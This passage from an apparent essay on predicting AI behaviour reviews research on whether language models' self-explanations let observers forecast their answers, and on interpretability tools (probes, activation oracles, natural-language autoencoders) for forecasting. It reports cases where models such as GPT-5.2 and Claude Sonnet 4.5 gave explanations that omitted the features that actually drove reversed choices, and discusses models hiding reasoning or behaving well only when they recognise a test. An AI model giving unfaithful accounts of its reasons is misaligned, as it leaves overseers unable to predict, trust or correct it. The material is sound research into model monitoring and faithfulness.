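| Sample of past actions | 5% | 65% | 0% |
| None | 0% | 35% | 0% |

With the sample of past actions, the language model identified that the agents moved north and south, and inferred that an agent in the northernmost row could not go further north. This was enough to predict many of their moves, but the model never identified the reason for them. Zhang and colleagues call such predictions right for the wrong reasons. With the rules, the model usually identified the correct strategy but made fewer correct predictions. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the rules covering only the current action, which often left too little information to predict the next one. Each percentage comes from only 20 cases, so the difference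 between 65% and 40% (13 correct predictions against 8) could easily be due to chance.

The rules helped most when the agent's behaviour differed from what an observer would expect. Zhang and colleagues picked situations in which an exploring agent and one that helped immediately would take the same action now but different actions next. For agents that helped immediately, the language model predicted the next action correctly 80% of the time without extra information and 85% with the rules. For exploring agents, its accuracy was 30% without extra information, 5% with past actions and 90% with the rules. Without extra information, the model tended to predict that agents would help immediately, and human participants often assumed the same.

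Participants were poor judges of the explanations' quality. Forty people compared pairs of explanations and clearly preferred those based on the rules to those based on past actions. About half of the explanations based on past actions contained invented facts or reasoning, but people liked these no less than the accurate ones.

The policy graphs of Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues avoid some of this by computing intentions from counts of what the agent did and what followed. Users can look for behaviour that no proposed goal explains, then propose another goal or conclude that the agent is acting irrationally. They also set how committed to a goal the agent must appear before the method attributes an intention to it. A higher threshold makes the explanations more reliable, but they then cover less of the behaviour. The counts also describe only the environment where they were collected. A policy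 graph of the treatment agent from the original clinic would contain no counts of how patients on the second drug respond to either treatment.

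## Language models that explain their own answers

People can ask a language model why it gave an answer, which they couldn't do with AlphaGo or the treatment agent. The reply is usually fluent and often sounds right, but there is no log, like the Explainer's for the rover, connecting it to the process that produced the answer. Researchers therefore check whether the explanation helps someone predict what the model will answer next.

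### How the test works

Suppose a language model judges from patients' records whether they have heart disease. A test of its explanations goes as follows:

1. The model judges that a 62-year-old patient has heart disease, and explains that the patient's age was the main reason.
2. The experimenter alters the record, for example by making the patient 45.
3. An observer who has seen the original record and answer predicts the model's answer for the altered record.
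4. The observer reads the explanation and predicts again.
5. The model judges the altered record, and the experimenter scores both predictions against its answer.

Over many such cases, the first prediction is the baseline for the second. Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal developed this before-and-after design in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), where people predicted a model's behaviour with and without several kinds of explanation. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), Chen, Zhong and colleagues were the first to test free-text explanations on altered questions.

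In one example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people rarely eat pork. This explanation was accurate about Morocco, but it would mislead a reader trying to predict GPT-4's other answers. The reader would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but GPT-4 said that it isn't.

Chen and colleagues asked human annotators to work out what each explanation implied for the altered questions. On yes-or-no questions, the model's answer matched the implied one about 80% of the time. Explanations that people found more correct and coherent did not lead to better predictions. When the researchers made the model justify an answer it had not chosen, the match rate fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the test can detect a bad explanation. But the annotators never predicted without an explanation, so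 we can't tell how much the explanations contributed to the 80%.

A prediction can also fail even when the explanation is faithful. Suppose a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea, and explains that a hummingbird weighs two grams and a pea one. An observer must then predict whether the model will say that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. The explanation gives the model's belief about the pea's weight but not the bill's. A bill weighs about a gram, so an observer who knows this predicts "yes". If the model believes that a bill weighs two grams, it will answer "no" while reasoning exactly as it explained. Chen and colleagues told annotators to fill such gaps with their own knowledge, because checking the model's beliefs for every question would have taken too long. Some of the wrong predictions may therefore come from missing beliefs rather than unfaithful explanations.

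### Eighteen models and 7,000 altered questions

Older tests of faithfulness added a hint to the question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one answer. If the model switched to that answer without mentioning the hint, its explanation was unfaithful. Newer models rarely switch answers because of such hints, so these tests now provide little evidence about whether their explanations are faithful.

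Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, returned to prediction. They took 1,000 pairs of original and altered questions from each of seven datasets. Three datasets were medical (heart disease, diabetes and the return of breast cancer), and three concerned whether an employee would leave, whether someone earned over $50,000, and whether a bank customer would open a deposit. The seventh consisted of moral dilemmas for a driverless car.

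In the first six datasets, the altered question was another record from the same dataset that differed in at most two features. This reduces the dollar bill problem, because the observer rarely needs a belief about something entirely new. It also avoids impossible cases. An earlier method that changed one feature at a time produced a patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause after 40.

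Eighteen models answered and explained, ranging from very small ones to GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were among the leading models when the experiments ran in January 2026. The observers were five language models, and the reported accuracies are averages over all five. Because a good baseline leaves less to gain, Mayne and colleagues divide the gain by the largest gain possible. They call the result normalized simulatability gain (NSG):

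$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

If explanations raise accuracy from 0.70 to 0.79, the NSG is 0.09/0.30 = 0.30, meaning the explanations removed 30% of the observers' errors. An NSG of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative NSG means the explanations made predictions worse.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | Pairs on which all five observers were wrong |
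|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Every model's explanations helped on average, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11.0% to 36.5% of the achievable gain. The smallest models had the least useful explanations, but beyond a modest size, bigger models did no better. Gemma 3 4B scored highest, though it is far smaller than the leading models.

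Even perfect explanations could not have brought the NSG to 100%, because a model sometimes gives different answers to the same question. Mayne and colleagues estimated the ceiling for two models by asking each question many times. The ceiling was 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. Both models scored about 35%, so randomness accounts for only a minor part of the shortfall.

Some of the gain came from correcting the observers' tendency to predict too often, without explanations, that the answer would change. As an observer, Qwen 3 32B wrongly predicted a change in 38.8% of the cases where the answer had stayed the same, but in only 20.4% after reading the explanation. An observer could get part of this benefit just by predicting change less often. The two strongest observers made this mistake less often without explanations, and explanations improved their accuracy by only about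 5 points, compared with 11 or 12 for the other three.

NSG also varied widely between subjects. It was 42.8% on the diabetes questions but 6.0% on the moral dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B's explanations made predictions much worse (−30.4%). In a further test on Qwen 3 32B, NSG fell as the researchers allowed more features to differ. Explanations therefore seem most informative about cases very similar to the one explained, but a forecaster facing a distribution shift needs help with much less similar cases.

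The models also rated their confidence in each answer. Explanations of high-confidence answers raised the observers' accuracy by 11.9 points, compared with 4.5 points for low-confidence answers. But the high-confidence answers were correct only 57% of the time, compared with 68% for the low-confidence ones. Users might therefore do well to use the rating to judge how far to trust the explanation, not the answer.

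### A choice between four men and four women

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers predict wrongly after reading it. This happened in about 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model. For GPT-5.2 the rate was 7.7%, or about 540 of the 7,000 pairs. The measure slightly overstates how often explanations mislead, because the observers would have been wrong in some of these cases even without the explanation.

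In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide what a driverless car with failed brakes should do. The car could continue ahead into a concrete barrier, killing the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women who were crossing on a red signal. Each group included two doctors and an executive. GPT-5.2 chose to continue ahead. Without mentioning anyone's sex, it explained that the number of deaths was equal, that staying on course is generally better than swerving, and that pedestrians deserve special protection even when they cross illegally.

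The altered question put four women in the car and four men on the crossing, and left everything else the same. Each reason GPT-5.2 had given still favoured hitting the barrier, so an observer who believed the explanation would have predicted that choice. But GPT-5.2 chose to swerve, killing the men. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar explanation, based on a principle of not actively causing harm, and made the same reversal.

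A preference for sparing women would explain both choices, but one pair of answers is too little to establish that either model has it. Each model answered each version only once, so some reversals could be due to chance. The case still shows Davidson's distinction between having a reason and acting on it. GPT-5.2 could cite good reasons for continuing ahead, but those reasons did not determine its choice, at least the second time.

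In the income questions, misleading explanations were more common when education or occupation changed, but not when race, sex or age changed. In the breast cancer questions, a change in radiation therapy raised the rate of misleading explanations by 83%. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly have trouble putting into words how they use the features that matter for the task. Some individual cases do look as if the model is hiding a socially awkward reason. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married earned over $50,000, and gave her executive job as the main reason. It reversed its answer for a divorced black woman with the same job and education, although its explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status.

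The method cannot score every explanation. In another dilemma, GPT-5.2 explained that it was choosing arbitrarily because the two outcomes were equally bad. To check this, an experimenter would have to ask the question many times and see whether the answers varied.

### When people make the predictions

All of the observers in that study were language models, but people, such as doctors and customers, also read explanations. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested both people and language models. They altered yes-or-no trivia questions in seven ways. Language models wrote three of the sets of altered questions, and the other four followed fixed recipes, such as replacing "all" with "some" or adding a relevant fact.

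Explanations raised the average accuracy of a weaker language-model observer by 30 to 32 percentage points and that of a stronger one by 15 to 16. Twenty-eight human volunteers, who predicted GPT-4's answers, improved only from 61.4% to 63.4%. This gain of about 15 correct predictions out of 700 could be due to chance. Meanwhile, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The Delft computer game had already shown a gap between how predictable an agent seemed and how well people predicted it, but here the explanations themselves widened the gap.

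The volunteers' notes give some idea of why. They did well when an explanation stated a criterion they could apply directly to the altered question. But when one explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, a volunteer took this to mean the model would judge police work dangerous. Hong and Roth give the comparison as an example of a persuasive detail that had no bearing on the model's next answer.

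The difference between people and language models may be partly due to the scoring. The language-model observers first decided whether they had enough information to make a prediction, so an explanation could raise their score just by making them decline less often. The language model's predictions also matched people's only about 60% of the time on the questions both answered, when coin tosses would match half the time. So the large gains that Mayne and colleagues report are good evidence that explanations contain usable information, but weak evidence that people can use it.

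### Reasoning, justification or the sentence that mattered

Besides a model's own explanation, an observer could read a feature attribution, which identifies the parts of the input that most affected the answer. A program finds these parts by altering pieces of the text and recording how the model's output changes, so the result does not depend on the model's description of itself.

Hong and Roth (2026) compared the two kinds of explanation in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*. Three small models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5 mini predicted each model's answer to a second question about the same passage. There were 1,204 pairs of questions. The table shows how much each kind of explanation raised the share of exactly correct predictions, as a range across the three models.

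| What the observer read | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Reasoning the model wrote before answering | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| The most influential sentence in the passage | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| That sentence and its most influential words | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| A justification the model wrote after answering | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| The attribution, rewritten in fluent prose by GPT-4o mini | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The most influential word | −1.1 to 0.6 |

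Quoting a sentence in a stiff template ("The model mainly relies on ...") was several times as useful as a polished version. Chen and colleagues had similarly found that the explanations people preferred were no more informative. The attribution was also more useful than the models' own justifications, so an observer trying to predict a model may sometimes learn more from experiments on it than from its explanations of itself.

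The studies disagree about whether a model's reasoning is more useful than its finished explanation. Reasoning was far better here, but it made no clear difference in Hong and Roth's trivia study. Mayne and colleagues found that the finished explanations were consistently better for the Qwen 3 models. The reasoning in their study averaged 722 words and the explanations 135, so the observers may have missed the important points in the reasoning.

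The questions about Wikipedia passages also make reasoning useful in a way that has little to do with self-knowledge. In the paper's example of a success, the second question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The model's reasoning had already noted that the passage did not mention this office, which nearly revealed the answer. If the reasoning mainly helps by summarising the passage, it should also help to predict other models that read the same passage, and it did. Reasoning from Llama 3 raised exact matches by 24.0 points for predictions of Llama 3 itself and by an average of 18.2 points for predictions of the other two models, so about three quarters of the gain was not specific to Llama 3.

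### Does a model know something its observers lack?

Mayne and colleagues tested whether a model's own explanations help observers predict its behavior more than another model's explanations would. They replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer, then had observers use it to predict the original model's behavior.

| Family of the model to predict | NSG with its own explanation | NSG with an outsider's explanation |
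|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every model family, a model's own explanation improved predictions more than explanations from other models did, even when those other models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged self-knowledge, meaning information about the model that an outsider could not get from its questions and answers. But the advantage is small. The other models' explanations provided 88% to 95% of the benefit, and with a baseline accuracy of around 72%, the difference is roughly one more correct prediction in every hundred.

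In some cases, though, observers can predict a model's answer correctly only when they see that model's own explanation. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a saleswoman would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2 mainly cited her short time at the company, and Sonnet cited her low pay for someone of her age and education. In an altered version of her record, she had been there longer and had a postgraduate degree. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, while Sonnet still predicted that she would leave. All five observers predicted both new answers correctly when they saw each model's own explanation, and got both wrong when the researchers swapped the explanations.

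The idea for this comparison came from *Looking Inward* (2024), by Felix Binder and colleagues. They trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model on records of the first model's behaviour. The first model still predicted its own behaviour better than the second did. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), this suggests that the first model had access to information that its behaviour alone did not reveal.

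Later work has given several reasons for doubt. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that Binder's models needed special training, and that one model may predict better than another for reasons unrelated to introspection. Its experiments used models without such training and compared their replies to questions, such as whether a sentence was grammatical, with the probabilities they assigned to sentences. A model's replies matched its own probabilities no better than other models' replies matched them.

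Other researchers have argued that a model is best at predicting models similar to it, and that it is most similar to itself. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey accepts a version of this. He thinks that models predict themselves better than other models predict them, because the predictor and the model it predicts have learned all the same concepts, but that this doesn't show any awareness of their own processing. Two people who went to the same school might predict each other well for a similar reason.

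Apparent self-knowledge can also come from clues that anyone could read. Some models can tell whether they wrote a sentence at a high or low "temperature", a setting that controls how randomly they choose words. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) describes a test in which a second model judges the temperature from the same prompt and sentence. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) states that the second model did just as well, and that a model asked for a "factual" sentence tends to report a low temperature whatever the setting was.

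*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) found the same weakness in more elaborate experiments. Earlier researchers had sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's internal activity, shown the model some examples, and asked it to sort new ones. Its success suggested that it could read its own internal states. But a simple classifier given only the input words did as well or better. When Singh and colleagues based the groups on a direction of internal activity unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model did little better than it would have by always choosing the larger group.

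Singh and colleagues also re-examined an experiment by Lindsey, who had added the pattern for some concept to the internal activity of Claude models and asked whether they noticed anything. The models sometimes did, and they could not have learned this from the input. Singh and colleagues could not experiment on Claude in this way, so they used four models whose internals are public. In some trials they pushed the model towards a concept only through the wording of the prompt. The models often reported this as tampering too, even when told to distinguish prompts from changes to their internal activity. They may have been detecting that something was unusual rather than that someone had altered their internal activity.

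Other results are positive. Singh and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Dillon Plunkett and others, who trained models to give randomly chosen weights to the features of a choice. The models then reported those weights accurately, and controls ruled out guessing from the input. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) also claims to find evidence that models have privileged access to their own arbitrary preferences.

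Much of this dispute is about what counts as introspection, which a forecaster doesn't need to settle. In an online summary of their work, Mayne, Kang and colleagues suggest that models may have learned facts about themselves during training, because knowing their own abilities helps them plan long tasks. Plunkett's models could have stored their weights in the same way. Such facts would be as useful for prediction as direct access to the model's processing, as long as they stayed true. Further training could change the model's behaviour without updating its description of itself, so a developer would have to measure simulatability again after each update. Developers could also train for simulatability directly. Mayne and colleagues cite first steps by Hase and Potts (2026), and the CHIVE study has trained models to predict themselves.

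### From single answers to actions

In these simulatability tests, a model answers one question that contains everything it needs, whereas an agent with tools takes many actions, each depending on the result of the last. If an observer predicted each of ten yes-or-no choices with the accuracy that Mayne and colleagues measured for GPT-5.2, and errors were independent, the chance of predicting all ten would be about 4% without explanations and 14% with them. The observer might still predict the outcome, as spectators can predict that a grandmaster will win without predicting each move, but these experiments did not test that.

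Asking an agent in advance what it would do is also less reliable for a language model than for the rover. The rover's dry run uses the same beliefs and plans as a real order, but a language model asked about a situation sees a description of it instead of the files, error messages and command results it would see while acting. It may describe a cautious policy and then not apply it when a command fails for the third time. It may also lack the belief that matters, as with the dollar bill, because it doesn't yet know what it will find.

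In a direct test, an experimenter would ask the model what it would do, then put it in that situation with working tools and compare its actions with its answer. The question and the task should be in separate conversations, because a model that has just stated a plan may follow it to be consistent. The experimenter would also need baseline predictions from observers who know the task but not the model's answer. The written intentions in *MemeEconomy* allow part of this comparison, but only for choosing memes in a simulated market.

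The incentives may differ too, since a model has no obvious reason to misdescribe how it judges a diabetes record. Mayne and colleagues leave open whether their results would hold for a model trying to conceal its reasoning. Models could also behave differently when they recognise a test, though the study found clear signs that the model knew the situation was artificial in only six of more than 145,000 explanations. Four of those six came from Gemini 3 Pro recognising a well-known diabetes dataset.

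In a safety case, a hospital could cite a measured NSG as evidence that a model's explanations usually help an observer predict its judgements about similar patients. Mayne and colleagues warn that such an average may not be enough where safety requires a worst-case guarantee. A reader could not have told from the wording of GPT-5.2's answer about the barrier that it was one of the misleading ones.

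## Forecasts from a language model's internal activity

Developers who don't trust a model's account of itself can look inside the model instead. This can also help when behaviour isn't enough to go on. In the case of the medical agent, one fact about its world model would have allowed a forecast that even an unlimited record of its behaviour did not.

A language model turns each token, roughly a word or part of a word, into a long list of numbers, which each of its layers then changes. These numbers are the model's activations. They are easy to record, but people can't interpret them directly, so researchers have built several tools for reading them. A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect one thing in the activations, such as whether the model's answer will be wrong. A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation down into a few active features from a large set, each with a short label.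 An activation oracle is a second language model trained to answer questions about the first one's activations. A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in free-form text.

### Prices in another currency

Suppose someone asks a language model, "Does the following item cost between $5 and $12? Item: $8." The answer depends on whether the price is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper one. Earlier researchers had found that language models solve this task by computing intermediate facts like these. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) asked whether knowing this helps predict when Llama 3 8B will get an unfamiliar version of the question wrong.

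They first had to find where in the activations the model stores each fact. Suppose a second question has the same limits as the one above, but the item costs $15. If a researcher copies only the part of the activity that encodes whether the price is below the upper limit from the second question into the first, the model should answer no to the first. A search procedure looks for the part that most often produces the expected answer when swapped. Changing that part changes the answer, so it has a causal role.

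Huang and colleagues then used these parts in two ways. Counterfactual simulation takes the relevant part of the activity from a new question and inserts it into $k$ familiar questions that the model answers correctly. The forecast is the share of those questions to which the model then gives the answer that the inserted fact implies:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{answer}_i = \text{implied answer}_i\right]$$

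If the model has computed the fact properly, inserting that fact should work in any of these questions. If the insertion often fails, the model's answer to the new question is suspect.

Value probing takes less computation because it requires no insertions when forecasting. Huang and colleagues train a classifier to tell whether the fact is true or false from the same part of the activity, and use the classifier's confidence as the forecast. If the activity for a new question lies halfway between "true" and "false", the confidence is close to 0.5 and they expect the model to answer wrongly. Neither method needs examples of wrong answers.

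The unfamiliar questions are the original ones with a different currency format, such as a lira sign instead of a dollar sign. The arithmetic stayed the same, but Llama's accuracy fell from 96% to 91%. The table gives AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones.

| What the forecast uses | Familiar questions | Changed currency |
|---|---|---|
| The model's confidence in its first few tokens | 0.793 | 0.631 |
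| A probe on parts of the activity outside the causal ones | 0.595 | 0.556 |
| A probe on the last token of the question | 0.955 | 0.627 |
| A probe on the causal parts | 0.955 | 0.693 |
| Value probing | 0.888 | 0.777 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.907 | 0.856 |

On familiar questions, an ordinary probe on the last token did better than counterfactual simulation. But when the questions changed from dollars to another currency, the probe lost most of its advantage over guessing, presumably because it had learned signs of error that were specific to dollar questions and of little use for others.

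Huang and colleagues tried ten such changes across five tasks, and counterfactual simulation did best on eight. Its lead was small where researchers knew little about how the model solves the task. On multiple-choice exam questions with distracting text added, it scored 0.810, against 0.770 for the model's plain confidence. On longer prompts in an instruction-following task, it scored 0.860, lower than the 0.931 for the confidence of the answer tokens.

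The method also has to interpret the model's output correctly. A simpler version that compared only the first few tokens scored 0.624 on the changed currency, no better than the ordinary probe. The method works only after the model has processed a question, so it can be used to warn users not to rely on an answer, but not to forecast what the model will do with questions it hasn't yet been given.

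### Brackets that balance

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, attempted that second kind of forecast. They trained 270 very small language models to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. Two rules fitted the training strings. Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has as many opening as closing brackets. Under the nesting rule, every closing bracket must also match an earlier opening bracket. The string "())(" is valid under the counting rule but not under the nesting rule, because its third symbol closes a bracket that was never opened. The training data contained no such strings, so either rule could give near-perfect accuracy.

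When Li and colleagues tested the models on 1,000 strings of this kind, most models followed one rule or the other fairly consistently, but a few judged a string by its first symbol alone. These models had not done this on familiar strings, where it would have produced many errors, so a good test record would not have revealed it.

The forecast used attention patterns. An attention head is a part of the network that determines how much each earlier token contributes to the current step. In some models, a head's attention at the end of a string separated the positions where too many brackets had closed from the positions where they hadn't. Li and colleagues looked for such heads using only familiar strings. Models that had one usually followed the nesting rule on the new strings. This was true of models with two layers and of models with three, so the pattern was not just a sign of a deeper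 network. (Models with one layer had no such heads and never learned the nesting rule.)

They then disabled the patterns by forcing every head to pay equal attention to all earlier tokens. Models with heads that always attended more to the offending positions followed the nesting rule less well after the change. Models with heads that attended to those positions only when the string also ended with too many closing brackets followed the rule better. The second kind of head was far more common, so the most common pattern that predicted a model would follow the rule actually made the model worse at following it.

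Li and colleagues repeated the forecast with 79 models that turned English statements into questions, as in "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" and "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A model can form this question correctly by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the verb of the main clause. Heads that attended to the main verb predicted which rule a model would apply to sentences where the two rules produce different questions, but disabling those heads had almost no effect.

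### Does a good predictor have to be a cause?

Huang and colleagues conclude that only features the model uses can reliably predict what it will do. In the bracket models, a feature that worked against the behaviour still predicted it well. But the two teams were predicting different things. Huang and colleagues predicted which of one model's answers were right, using its activity on the new questions themselves. Li and colleagues predicted which rule each of many models had learned, using only activity on familiar strings.

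Part of a model can indicate what the model has learned without contributing to it. Li and colleagues suggest that the obstructive heads may be a side effect of learning the nesting rule, or may malfunction on unfamiliar strings. If they are a side effect, then like the lamp on the delivery robot's mast, they are a good predictor only while nobody interferes with the connection. A different training procedure might produce bracket models that have only the rule or only the heads.

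A feature's causal role can also change with the data. Disabling the attention patterns reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on unfamiliar strings, and the effects on the two kinds of string were only weakly correlated (0.24). Testing familiar strings alone would therefore have missed parts of the network that mattered a great deal on unfamiliar ones. Huang and colleagues also found some features in early layers that had strong causal effects but predicted errors poorly. They think the model computes these features easily whether or not it answers correctly.

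Researchers could settle the question by running both kinds of forecast on the same models. They would sort features by whether they cause the behaviour on familiar data, measure how well each group predicts behaviour on unfamiliar data, and repeat the test on models trained differently. If Huang and colleagues are right in general, the features with no causal role should lose more accuracy in the last step than the causal ones. Neither paper includes this comparison. The bracket method would also be hard to apply to a leading model, since nobody can train hundreds of versions of one to learn which patterns go with which behaviour.

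### Why Gemma misread a function

Both papers used tasks whose solution the researchers already understood. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested activation-reading tools on behaviour that nobody had planned. Its system, CHIVE, searches for odd behaviour in a model's replies, mostly to prompts from real conversations, and then runs experiments to find what triggers it.

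In one conversation, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a 50-line animation script that contained a function called randomNum, with parameters max and min. Despite these names, the function multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma usually worked through these steps correctly but then gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 replies, compared with 1 of 30 when the parameters were called a and b and everything else stayed the same.

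CHIVE runs in four stages:

1. The model under study answers each prompt 30 times.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers, flags an unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30% of the time, and writes a yes-or-no question that detects it.
3. Opus edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways, collects 30 new answers each time, and a second model counts how often the behaviour occurs.
4. Opus, acting as a judge, scores how well the experiments support the proposed explanation, and the researchers discard poorly supported cases.

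An investigation costs about $2 in fees for the models that run it. It produces an explanation, which Karvonen and colleagues don't treat as the truth because it may be partly wrong, and a set of measured results, which they do. From each investigation they take up to four claims, each stating that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and as false if it was at most 15. They leave out everything in between, so that chance variation in 30 answers rarely produces a wrong label. These are some of the edits to the randomNum prompt, with the label that this rule would give each claim:

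| Edit | Wrong answers out of 30 | Change in percentage points | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | | |
| Call the parameters a and b | 1 | −83 | True |
| Call them multiplier and offset | 3 | −77 | True |
| Ask Gemma to find bugs | 13 | −43 | Left out |
| Call them upper and lower | 17 | −30 | Left out |
| Add a comment explaining what each parameter does | 22 | −13 | False |
| Show the function without the rest of the script | 28 | +7 | False |

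The test is hard because the false claims are plausible. A programmer might well expect that a comment explaining the parameters would prevent the mistake, and Opus had tried these edits because they seemed promising.

### Three tools and no improvement

In the main test, Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and a claim, and gave a probability that the claim was true. In the baseline condition it had only the conversation. In each of the other conditions it could also use one tool up to five times. One tool was an activation oracle, which it could question about any stretch of the conversation. With the other two, it chose up to 32 tokens at a time and received either the NLA's descriptions or the 15 most active features from a sparse autoencoder. Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as forecasters. The table gives AUROC on 1,294 claims about Gemma.

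| Forecaster | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any forecaster, and two tools made Gemini's forecasts much worse. The tools did not help with claims about a second model, Qwen3 8B, either. Karvonen and colleagues tried to find an improvement by varying the number of consultations and tokens, and by leaving Claude Fable 5 running overnight to find better instructions for using each tool. With Opus as the forecaster, the differences across their settings ranged from −0.012 to +0.004, and none was distinguishable from zero. All four researchers had helped to create activation oracles, and three had also helped to create the NLA, so they had no obvious motive to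 find that the tools fail.

They also let Qwen3 8B reason in writing before it answered, which raised the baseline to 0.87, but the tools still added nothing. The written reasoning could be misleading. When a user asked for a story about two shows from a list of 14, the model always picked *Phineas and Ferb*, which was first on the list, and cited the show's popularity in its reasoning. When the show came last, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 answers.

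### The missing link

The forecaster, Opus, did use the tools. In one case, Gemma had recommended a program called MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. Opus had to predict whether Gemma would change its advice if the user added that the chatbot must reply in natural language. Opus was undecided until it consulted the NLA, whose descriptions didn't distinguish between programs that generate text and programs that don't. It then correctly predicted that the added requirement would not change Gemma's advice.

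In another case the NLA misled Opus. A user asked what kinds of goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up the goals of a channel called "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. Gemma was copying the name from elsewhere in the prompt, where it was the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's descriptions were about giving examples of famous streamers, and xqc is one. Opus therefore judged that changing the default would make no difference, but the change stopped the behaviour. Without the NLA, Opus had leaned towards the right answer.

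Karvonen and colleagues think the tools fail because their output usually includes both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the causal link between them. They checked this for the NLA on 479 claims in which the edit did change the behaviour, and found the causal link in its descriptions for three of them (0.6%). The figure was only 1.2% when they searched the descriptions of every token, so the low rate was not just due to Opus choosing the wrong tokens.

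Vaguer hints were common but not very informative. The NLA's output contained some support for the link in 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones. On their own, these hints predicted the label with an AUROC of 0.60, and adding them to a forecast based on the conversation improved it by 0.001. When no link was stated, Opus tended to conclude that the edit wouldn't matter. With the NLA, Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, and the two changes roughly cancelled out.

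This diagnosis is plausible, although the count covers only one of the three tools and relies on a language model's reading of the output. It also fits Davidson's point about reasons. A description of Gemma's activity is like a list of what the late robot had in its memory, and such a list would not show what made the robot roll. Huang and colleagues avoided the problem by changing the activity and observing the result.

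Karvonen and colleagues leave open how to fix it. Activations may not contain enough information about causes, in which case a tool would need to examine the network's weights or the circuits that connect its parts. If activations do contain that information, better tools or instructions could extract it.

### How far the negative result extends

Karvonen and colleagues allowed the forecasters only to read. They ruled out editing the prompt because that would be running the experiment, and changing the activations because that would come close to it. The result is therefore not evidence against methods like counterfactual simulation. It is also unclear how well any forecaster could have done by reading alone, since some effects of an edit may be impossible to predict without trying it.

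Karvonen and colleagues also selected the behaviours, choosing ones that were surprising, fairly frequent and traceable to a feature of the prompt that someone could edit. They removed claims with vague causes, edits that changed several things at once, and results they could not reproduce. Restoring all of these raised the number of claims about Gemma to 4,433 but did not make the tools look any better. But the test can't include a behaviour whose cause no edit can isolate.

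That matters because anyone who has the model can find out what an edit does by making it. The tools would be most valuable where this is impossible, such as finding out whether a model behaved well only because it recognised, without saying so, that it was being tested. Karvonen and colleagues treat their test as a stand-in for such cases and failure on it as a bad sign. Someone could reply that a tool might still detect hidden thoughts well even if it can't forecast the effect of renaming a parameter.

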